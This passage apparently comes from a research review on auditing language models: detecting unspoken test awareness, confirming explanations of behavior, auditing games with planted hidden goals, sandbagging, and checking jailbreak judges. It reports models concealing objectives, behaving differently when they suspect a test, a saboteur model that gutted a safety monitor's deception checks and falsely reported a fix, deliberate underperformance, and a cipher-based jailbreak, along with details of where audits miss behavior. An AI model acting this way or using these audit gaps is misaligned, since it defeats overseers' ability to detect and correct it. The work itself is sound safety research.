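A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, and it may not mention that it has recognized the test. Nobody can directly observe a model's belief that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether NLA descriptions changed in situations where that belief should change. They took the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if a judge model found a reference to testing in any of them. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

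They made three comparisons:

- Tests and real use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own output.
- Steering. The researchers added a vector to the model's activations that represented the difference between a prompt announcing a test and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding it raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness.
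- Realism. Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

As a negative control, they ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts of real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions probably identified the topic correctly, and the judge misclassified it as a belief.

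The researchers treat 4% as a rough noise level. But with 2 flags in 50, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 12%, so an evaluation with a rate of 6% isn't clearly different from real use. Judging 50 descriptions per transcript also brings back the multiple testing problem. Even if the judge wrongly flags only one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts will count as aware if its errors are independent. Controls therefore need the same number of tokens per transcript as the cases they are compared with.

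The method also misses cases. In one evaluation, a model that had the chance to blackmail an engineer sometimes wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The model stated this suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention testing.

The three comparisons are good evidence that the descriptions respond to something related to testing. They are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested, because each manipulation also changes how much test-like content the model is processing. None shows that awareness changed what the model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness, but they recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model was 20% sure it was in a test.

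### Testing an explanation by changing the prompt

If an explanation names something in the prompt as the cause, anyone who can query the model can test it directly. The agent that Karvonen and colleagues built does this automatically, as part of a system called CHIVE with four steps:

1. Sample. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
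2. Screen. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognizing the behavior, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Investigate. The investigator edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how the rate of the behavior changes. A thorough investigation runs 10 to 15 such experiments, including tests of rival explanations.
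4. Verify. A judge reads the record and scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

The Gemma coding error mentioned earlier is one of CHIVE's cases. A user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma into treating them as limits. The table shows how often Gemma made the error after each edit.

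| Change to the prompt | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Both parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Request to find bugs | 43% |

Renaming the parameters nearly eliminates the error, other names that suggest limits bring much of it back, and the rest of the script doesn't matter. These results strongly support the explanation. But the investigator's report also lists as refuted the idea that Gemma avoided pointing out a bug in order to seem helpful, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. That drop shows that the names don't fully explain the error, and it doesn't clearly refute the rival explanation.

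To score such experiments, Karvonen and colleagues turn each one into a claim that a certain edit changes the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They drop everything in between, which would exclude the bug-finding edit, with its change of 44 points.

The thresholds are far apart because 30 responses give only a rough estimate of how often a behavior occurs. If a behavior occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, the measured rate will still change by more than 15 percentage points about a quarter of the time, but it will almost never change by 50.

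Prompt changes can also test a model's explanation of its own behavior. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its written reasoning it attributed this choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

A full investigation costs about $2, excluding the cost of running the model under study. The same model usually investigates the behavior and judges the evidence, so both steps may share the same errors. This risk is smaller for the measured rates, because another model applies the fixed question to each response.

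### Three tools that didn't improve predictions

Karvonen and colleagues then used these claims to test activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs. A predictor model read a transcript and estimated the probability that a certain edit would change the behavior. It could call one of the tools up to five times, but it couldn't run the edit. The table gives the AUROC for telling true claims from false ones among 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

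| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. Changing the number of calls or tokens didn't help, nor did having another model optimize the prompts and settings overnight. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the model under study.

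The predictors did use the tools. Access to the NLA changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, mostly towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behavior, but they described a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the true claims.

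In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals of a Twitch channel that the user hadn't named. It chose "xqc", a famous streamer's name that was also the default value for a different tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behavior. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and had given the right answer.

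Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit with a different test. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If the model chose the marked answer but answered correctly without the mark, the mark had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer either way, the mark had not caused the error. A judge then used NLA descriptions to try to tell the two cases apart. Neither longer training nor the researchers' improvements to the NLA made the judge better at this, although the improvements helped on most other tests.

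Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper. He and Bazzani accept that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Alternatively, the information may be there, but current tools don't extract it.

NLAs do better at showing what information a model has extracted from a text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. Auditors with a strong model may therefore learn little about a weaker one this way, unless they want to know whether the weaker model itself extracted the information.

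### The dispute over hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for generating hypotheses to test with other methods. In the Russian case, they find it hard to imagine what question would have led an oracle to the same idea. On this view, frequent false details are tolerable if someone tests the ideas before relying on them.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that a language model could have guessed the published causes without seeing any activations. Three of the four researchers also worked on the NLA paper, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. The team described four behaviors from that paper without mentioning their causes. For each behavior, they asked two older Claude models, ten times each, for the five most likely causes. Both models finished training before the paper appeared. The table shows how often the published cause was the first guess and how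 often it was among the first three.

| Behavior | Published cause | Opus 4.1: first / top three | Opus 4.5: first / top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Translated prompts paired with untranslated replies in training | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Ignores a wrong tool result | Had already computed the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Chose the rhyme before starting the line | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
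| Repeats a wrong answer despite correct working | Memorized a wrong answer in training | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

These figures weaken the argument that NLAs supplied ideas nobody would otherwise have had. But four behaviors are a small sample, and people who knew the causes wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have hinted at those causes. An earlier study had also reported that Claude plans its rhymes, and that finding may have been in the models' training data. The test also starts from a behavior that someone has noticed and described. NLAs may be more useful for scanning many transcripts for unnoticed behavior, which Karvonen and colleagues accept as a real use.

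A list of guesses also still needs testing. Checking five guesses is easy if each test is a $2 set of prompt changes, so an NLA that picks out one of them saves little. Picking out the right one could save a lot of work if each test requires searching or changing the training data. The predictor experiment suggests that current NLAs don't do this reliably, but it covered only naturally arising behavior and causes that a prompt edit can reveal. NLAs have helped auditing agents investigate models with planted behaviors, where training leaves unusual concepts in the activations that don't appear in the prompt.

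The published NLA cases don't settle the matter either, because all four are successes. A fair comparison would also count the wrong hypotheses that NLAs suggested. Researchers could give one group of auditors an NLA and another group a list of guesses from a language model, then measure how long each group takes to confirm the cause of a behavior that nobody has explained yet.

### How to confirm an explanation of behavior

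When the suspected cause of a behavior is in the prompt, the first test should be to change the prompt and see if the behavior changes. This applies whether the explanation came from a person, an NLA or the model itself.

1. Write the explanation as a prediction about a specific edit, and fix the question that decides whether a response shows the behavior.
2. Measure the rate on the original prompt and on the edited one with new responses. Thirty of each are enough to detect a change of 50 points. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200 of each for an 80% chance of success.
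3. Change one thing at a time, and write the edit in several ways. Karvonen and colleagues had an agent carry out each edit again from a short description, and about 90% of the claims held up.
4. Include edits of similar size that should make no difference, and edits that test the main rival explanations. Report all of them, including intermediate results such as the 44-point change in the randomNum case.
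5. Try the explanation on new prompts. If the names "max" and "min" mislead Gemma, they should also do so in other functions that use them in an unusual way.

If the explanation came from an NLA, an auditor can first check its claims about the text and give more weight to themes that recur across tokens. Control transcripts show how often the same words appear when they don't apply. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looked for secret words that researchers had trained into models, and "book" appeared in 40% of one model family's descriptions even when the secret word was something else.

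A useful control for an oracle is to ask it the same question without activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also reverses the order of the two possible answers and averages the results, because an oracle may favor the answer it read last. When an auditor can list the possible answers, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) recommends having the oracle score each one, which was more accurate than the alternatives and gave a better measure of confidence. A negative answer from an oracle is weak evidence because oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

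Some explanations can't be tested cleanly by changing the prompt. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model refused to blackmail an engineer because it suspected it was being tested. Making the scenario more realistic might reduce the suspicion, but it would also change other details that could affect the decision. It helps to split the explanation into two claims: that the model suspected a test, and that the suspicion changed what it did.

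Manipulations like the three described earlier can provide evidence for the suspicion, with predictions written down in advance and controls that include harmless conversations about testing. A second tool that works differently, such as a simple classifier trained on activations, can provide a further check. Another useful check is to give a language model only the transcript and ask it the same question. If it gives the same answer as the NLA, the NLA hasn't added any evidence from inside the model.

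Showing that the suspicion changed the behavior requires intervening inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a simpler case. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers took the NLA's description at one token of the system prompt and changed "reward" to "penalty". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and the edit worked better than a random vector. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it couldn't have worked just by making a particular number more likely. However, the original behavior depended on the size of the reward and didn't reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

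For the blackmail case, the equivalent experiment would be to weaken the model's representation of being tested and measure whether it blackmails more often than after random changes of the same size. If an auditor suspects the training data is the cause and has access to it, they can search it for the source of the behavior, as in the Russian case, and ideally retrain a small model with and without the suspect examples.

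If none of this is possible, the explanation remains a hypothesis, and the report should claim only what the evidence supports. For example, an auditor could report that NLA descriptions mentioned testing in 12 of 50 evaluation transcripts and 2 of 50 ordinary ones. Claiming that the model behaved well because it knew it was being tested would go beyond that evidence.

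## Confirming hidden behaviors and measuring what audits miss

Changing a prompt can show why a model did something odd, but only after someone notices the behavior. Auditors also look for behaviors that nobody has noticed, including ones that a model denies when asked. If an audit finds nothing, either the model is harmless or the audit failed. To estimate how often audits fail, researchers plant behaviors in test models and count how many the auditors find.

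### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behavior into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 game in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden goal. Three teams found the goal, using techniques that included SAEs, searches of the training data and attacks on the model's behavior.

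The model's goal was to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The experimenters invented an Oxford study that listed 52 such errors, for example a preference for recipes with chocolate. They trained the model on documents about the study, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors it hadn't been trained to exploit, so it had probably learned the general goal and not just 47 separate habits. To win, an investigator had to find more than the preference for chocolate.

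People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time, so its success rate can be measured. The investigator agent that Anthropic built in 2025 succeeded in 13% of single runs on the same model. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time. Pooling many runs did no better than that, so either the runs shared mistakes or pooling lost some right answers. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

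Anthropic also tested its two other agents. In 88% of runs, the agent that writes behavioral tests produced a test that distinguished models with the target behavior from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. The agent that looks for worrying behavior in conversation found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. This figure measures sensitivity, not precision, so it doesn't account for the many other suspicious transcripts the agent produces, which a person has to read.

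In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the hidden-goal game with agents that could use an NLA, the tool that describes activations in words. Earlier agents had needed the training data to win, either to search it or to train an SAE on it. Agents with an NLA and no training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 13%, because a different model did the auditing.

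The advantage may be smaller in a real audit. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had located the model's knowledge of reward-model errors. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer wouldn't know which layer to choose. The scoring may also have favored NLAs. The grader at first gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals, so the researchers added a clause to its instructions, then adjusted them until the grader agreed with two people on 22 reports. That doesn't show how often the grader errs on other reports. The NLA mainly helped agents connect an odd behavior to the hidden goal and didn't significantly increase the number of such behaviors they found.

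### AuditBench and the ten guesses

AuditBench is a broader test than a single planted goal. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained each behavior in four ways, producing 56 models. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Before this training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The stronger method reduced both rates to about 2% or less.

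The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of the tools.

| Added tool | What the tool does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
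| Prefilling with a helper | The model has to continue a reply that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The investigator reads summaries of 50 conversations that Petri held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A vector added to the activations is supposed to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts. Without it, the same three techniques were no better than chat alone, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. The investigator never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

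Honesty steering made the results worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator noticed that their answers differed from the unsteered answers and pursued false leads. A confession under steering is therefore weak evidence unless an unmodified model, steered in the same way, doesn't confess.

A run counts as a success if at least one of its ten guesses is right. If each successful run contains exactly one right guess, a 58% success rate means that only about 6% of all guesses are right. The true share could be higher, because several guesses may describe the planted behavior and others may describe real quirks that Llama already had. But a developer who receives ten guesses about a commercial model has no known answer to check them against. AuditBench also contains no models without a planted behavior, so it can't measure how often the investigator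 would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none.

### How much ten clean runs rule out

Repeating an audit seems like an easy way to miss fewer behaviors. If each run has a 35.5% chance of finding a behavior, ten independent runs will all miss it about 1% of the time (0.645^10).

That calculation uses the average, and some behaviors are much harder to find. For example, one AuditBench model expresses skepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. Using chat alone, the investigator found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, ten independent runs would all miss it about 52% of the time, and reducing the chance of missing it to below 5% would take 47 runs.

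The difference affects how much a clean result should reassure an auditor. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain behavior, and ten runs find nothing. The probability falls to about 0.1% if each run had a 35.5% chance of finding the behavior, but only to 5.5% if each run had a 1 in 16 chance.

An average can also hide behaviors that an investigator never finds. If it found half of all behaviors in 71% of runs and the other half in none, the average would still be 35.5%, but the investigator would miss half of the behaviors even after ten runs. The rate for a single behavior is also uncertain. With 1 success in 16 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.2% to 30%, so the chance that ten runs all miss the behavior could be anywhere from 3% to 98%.

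Changing the tool can help far more than adding runs. On the same model, the investigator found the skepticism about regulation in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with helper-written prefills. At these rates, one run with prefills is more likely to find it than 40 runs with chat alone.

Runs of the same agent also share blind spots, so they aren't independent. In another AuditBench behavior, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An agent that never claims to work at Anthropic will miss this however often it runs. Chat alone rarely revealed the behavior, and none of the tools that read or change activations helped. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to be from Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16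 on another.

A tool that reveals one behavior can distract from another. With Petri's summaries, the investigator recognized excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it recognized a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. The investigator relied on the summaries and questioned the model roughly one-third as often.

Investigators sometimes miss a behavior even after the evidence has turned up. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery. An audit report should therefore include the transcripts, so that someone else can look for what the investigators overlooked.

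Extra runs also produce more guesses, and someone has to test each one. Ten AuditBench runs can yield 100 guesses, most of them probably wrong.

### False alarms on harmless models

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured false positives directly. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data. An attacker can use fine-tuning to remove the model's safeguards with data that looks innocent. The researchers gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 the customer's data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked the agent for a risk score from 0 to 10.

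The agent audited each of eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes 20 times. With all its tools and a threshold of 9, it flagged the model in 56.2% of the audits of attacks and 1% of the audits of harmless models. If 1 in 100 fine-tuned models is malicious, about 36% of flags would be right, by the formula for precision given earlier. In 10,000 models, the agent would flag about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

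The 1% comes from one false alarm in 100 audits. Even if the audits were independent, the true rate could be as high as 4.7%, which would reduce precision to about 11%. But they weren't, because all 100 involved the same five harmless models. If the agent tends to misjudge a certain kind of data, such as text in a rare language, auditing the same model 20 times adds little information about other models. Even with no false alarms, testing only five models would be consistent with a true rate of up to 45%.

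The result also depends heavily on that one false alarm. With a threshold strict enough to exclude it, the agent would have caught only 6.2% of attacks. With a different set of tools, the agent caught 45.3% with no false alarms. In a pooled version, one agent reviewed ten earlier audits and could investigate further. Using only the training data and conversations with the models, it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. To avoid picking a combination that did well by chance, a developer should choose the tools and threshold before testing on new models.

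Some of the high scores for harmless models had a real basis. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak a harmless model. The resulting transcript would show a real vulnerability, but it would be poor evidence that the customer planted anything.

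Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original helps separate the two. In one attack, the training data taught the model a cipher. The auditor worked it out from three examples and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The original replied that the message looked scrambled, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. A standard set of harmful questions in plain English would have missed this.

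### Three saboteurs and two controls

The audit by Treutlein and colleagues also included harmless models, but only two. The researchers made three versions of Claude that sabotage work at Anthropic but were not trained to hide it. An automated agent then produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the sabotaging models. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for all three and below 50% for both harmless models.

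All five verdicts were right, which is some evidence of skill, since tossing a coin for each model would sort all five correctly only 3% of the time. But five models are too few to give a useful error rate for the next one. With only two harmless models, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is 78%, and with three saboteurs, the lower limit on sensitivity is 37%.

The case against the saboteurs rested on transcripts as well as the score. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the functions that check for deception and reported that the problem was fixed. Anyone can read that transcript and judge it. The verdicts on the harmless models are harder to support because they depend on how thoroughly the audit searched. One harmless model had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and Bowman cleared it after failing to find further clear examples.

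Without human help, the agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on individual transcripts, it almost always identified the sabotage by the other two, but it left this out of its overall summary. Those two models' average scores were also no worse than those of the harmless models. Averages over thousands of transcripts can hide a few serious cases. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behavior.

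### Do planted behaviors resemble natural ones?

All these success rates come from test models, and how researchers build them can change the results a lot. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger training against confessing, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. On the second group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, probably because continuing raw text resembles how they learned the behavior.

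In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each behavior. Some methods may produce stronger behaviors, which are easier to spot, so they adjusted the training to make each behavior appear about equally often across methods. Detection still varied widely, and the ranking of the methods changed from one behavior to another.

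The researchers then had each model generate conversations and trained a fresh model of a different type on them. An activation oracle led investigators to the right behavior 41.1% of the time in the original test models but only 16.3% of the time in these copies, although the behavior was about equally common in both. For copies of models trained on preferences between pairs of answers, the rate was 5.6%. This may be because the original training data was written in an unusual style that left traces in the activations, while the copies learned from more ordinary text.

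Szablewski and colleagues also added the data for one behavior to a stage of the model's normal training, which is closer to how a fault might arise by accident. The resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret. This suggests that many test models make auditing tools look better than they are. But these models had only about a billion parameters and their behaviors were harmless, so the size of the effect in a large commercial model is unknown.

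Test models can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behavior often damages a model's other abilities. Two of the cake-baking models each gave the false facts 71% of the time, but one of them repeated itself endlessly in ordinary chats. The researchers examined 19 such models with the logit lens, a tool that turns activations into word predictions. It revealed the behavior more clearly in models that kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The models also differed in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that the damage hid the behavior. Still, it makes sense to check that a test model can hold a normal conversation before concluding that a tool can't find its behavior.

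Auditing is harder still when someone is trying to fool the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained the models and tried to mislead the auditors, partly by adding distracting behaviors that made harmless results look suspicious. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly. In a second phase, they could train the models further, and a single worked example made one sandbagging model's scores jump, which exposed it. Even then, they classified only two of five correctly, while random guessing would average two and a half.

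Five models are again too few for a reliable error rate. But the contrast with the saboteur audit, which got five out of five, shows that audit success depends heavily on whether the model's makers are trying to hide something. The sandbagging game may be harder than real audits, because its red team could train deception into the models directly. Natural faults may involve no such training, but they may also lack the traces that make planted behaviors easy to find.

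No single success rate from test models therefore carries over to a real model. A developer can test an audit on several kinds of model, including copies like those in *The Model Organism Lottery*, and report the lowest sensitivity along with the average. If the audit works only on models trained on documents and finds nothing in a commercial model, that is weak evidence that the commercial model has no hidden behaviors.

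### How to confirm a reported behavior

Suppose an investigator reports that a model argues against AI regulation whenever a user asks about a specific bill. Its evidence is four long conversations. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Use fresh prompts.** Someone who hasn't seen the four conversations writes 200 ordinary questions about AI bills. A judge model applies one fixed question to every answer: does it argue against the bill without being asked to? The prompts don't mention hidden behaviors, and nobody steers the model or begins its replies.

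2. **Compare it with an unmodified sibling.** The best comparison is a model that had the same training except for the part under suspicion. The saboteur audit shows why this matters. All five of its models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved more than the version of Claude that the public uses. A comparison with the public version would have made all five look guilty.

3. **Estimate both rates.** If the suspect model argues against the bill in 64 of 200 answers and the sibling does so in 14, the rates are 32% and 7%. The difference is 25 points, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 32. The investigator's "whenever" was wrong, but the behavior is real. Another 200 questions about bills on farming or housing would show whether the model opposes AI regulation in particular or regulation in general.

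4. **Run benign controls.** The investigator audits several harmless models mixed in with the suspect one, without knowing which is which. If it reports opposition to AI regulation in many of them, its original report deserves little weight. These should be different models, because 20 audits of one model mostly measure how the investigator treats that model. The same reports can also test the judge. Matching guesses about one model against the planted behavior of another shows how often a vague guess counts as a success by chance.

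5. **Check whether the investigator induced the behavior.** An auditor can replay the user's side of the four conversations to the sibling. If the sibling also ends up opposing the bill, the conversation probably caused it. Removing leading questions one at a time can show which of them mattered. If the behavior appears only after steering, a prefilled reply or an instruction to play a role, the report has to include that condition. What the model does in an ordinary task is better evidence than what it admits under pressure.

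Many commercial models have no true sibling. Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with a reference version, so lacking one also makes behaviors harder to find. An earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, can substitute, but other changes made since then could explain a difference. Without any good comparison, the auditor can still report that the model argued against the bill in 32% of answers, but can't conclude that someone trained it to do so.

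If an audit finds nothing, the auditor should report what the audit could have found. This requires running the same procedure, with the same tools and number of runs, on test models that have the behavior. For example, the report could state that ten runs found no hostility to AI regulation in a commercial model, and that the same procedure detected it in 9 of 12 test models built in four different ways. The report should also list how the other three test models were trained, because the commercial model may resemble one of them.

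## Confirming jailbreaks and software vulnerabilities

Some of the vulnerabilities that red-teaming agents report are easier to check than a hidden behavior. If an agent reports that a malformed file crashes a program, anyone can check by opening the file in that program. Jailbreaks can rarely be checked this way, because someone has to decide whether the model's reply gives the help that the developer meant to withhold. When there are thousands of replies, a judge model usually makes that decision, so the first step in confirming a jailbreak is to check the judge model.

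Running an exploit proves that something breaks, but a person usually still has to decide whether an attacker could cause the break and gain anything from it.

### How people check a judge model

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares how well leading models resist jailbreaks in five areas of serious misuse. Its judge, built on GPT-5.4-mini, scores each reply on how fully it complies, whether it answers the original request, and how much it contains from a list of harmful details written for that request. A reply counts as a jailbreak only if all three scores are high enough.

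Five members of the red team at FAR.AI, the research organization behind the leaderboard, labelled 600 replies by hand to measure the judge's errors. A purely random sample might have contained too few real jailbreaks to estimate how many the judge misses, so the researchers drew 400 replies from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed often. These replies covered all five areas, and the judge had flagged about half of them. The other 200 were random replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

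The labelers first agreed on their criteria using ten shared examples. To count as a jailbreak, a reply had to give specific, usable guidance toward the original goal, regardless of whether it opened with an apology or enthusiasm. Two people independently labeled a fifth of the sample, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80.

The judge and the labels disagreed on 84 replies. Reviewers relabelled these without seeing the judge's verdict or the first label. They decided that 16 of the judge's 74 apparent misses weren't jailbreaks, and that 2 of its 10 apparent false positives were jailbreaks. The table shows the final rates.

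| Area | False positives | Missed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Chemical | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 8 of 42 (19%) |
| Cyber | 0 of 92 (0%) | 5 of 44 (11%) |
| Explosives | 1 of 85 (1.2%) | 14 of 52 (27%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91 (2.2%) | 11 of 48 (23%) |
| All | 8 of 354 (2.3%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |

The judge rarely mistook a failed attack for a success, but it missed almost a quarter of the real jailbreaks and a third of those in biology. It had no false positives in biology, but that result is based on only 20 replies, so the true false-positive rate there could still be as high as 14%.

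The blind review probably made the judge look slightly better than it is. Before the review, the rates were 2.9% and 28.5%. Reviewers looked only at disagreements, so every label they changed turned an error into an agreement. Relabeling some of the other 516 replies could have exposed mistakes that the judge and the first labeler shared.

How the researchers chose the sample matters more. Among the 400 replies from Grok and Gemini, people found real jailbreaks in 28% of those the judge hadn't flagged. The judge had flagged about half the sample, so the jailbreaks it missed are a modest share of all the jailbreaks there. If it flagged only 10% of replies in a full run, and the rest were like the unflagged ones here, it would miss about 72% of jailbreaks. The 23.6% miss rate therefore applies only to runs with a similar mix of flagged and unflagged replies. Anyone who samples by the judge's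 verdict should weight each group by its share of the full run before quoting a miss rate.

After the review, none of the 200 replies from Claude and GPT counted as a jailbreak, so the miss rate comes entirely from Grok and Gemini, and nobody has measured how many jailbreaks this judge misses in replies from Claude or GPT. The leaderboard's main result is a count of universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that succeed on at least 75% of the requests in one area. Among 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, Timm and colleagues found 63 that were universal against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking is probably still right, because the gap is so large.

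### Two studies that define their error rates differently

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three models with harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all 1,440 replies, and two human experts labelled 270 of them. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. The judge appears to have a slightly higher false-positive rate than the leaderboard's judge and a much lower false-negative rate.

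However, the percentages have different denominators. Said and Sani divided both kinds of error by all 270 replies, so their percentages correspond to 10 false positives and 26 misses. Timm and colleagues divided false positives by the number of harmless replies, and misses by the number of real jailbreaks. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that the experts labelled about 195 of the 270 replies unsafe. By the leaderboard's definitions, the judge missed about 13% of real jailbreaks (26 of 195) and wrongly flagged about 13% of harmless replies (10 of 75).

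Its false-positive rate is thus almost six times that of the leaderboard judge. If 5% of attacks succeed, the precision formula given earlier implies that about 64% of the leaderboard judge's flags would be right, compared with about 26% of the Gemini judge's. A report that quotes judge error rates should include the four underlying counts so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

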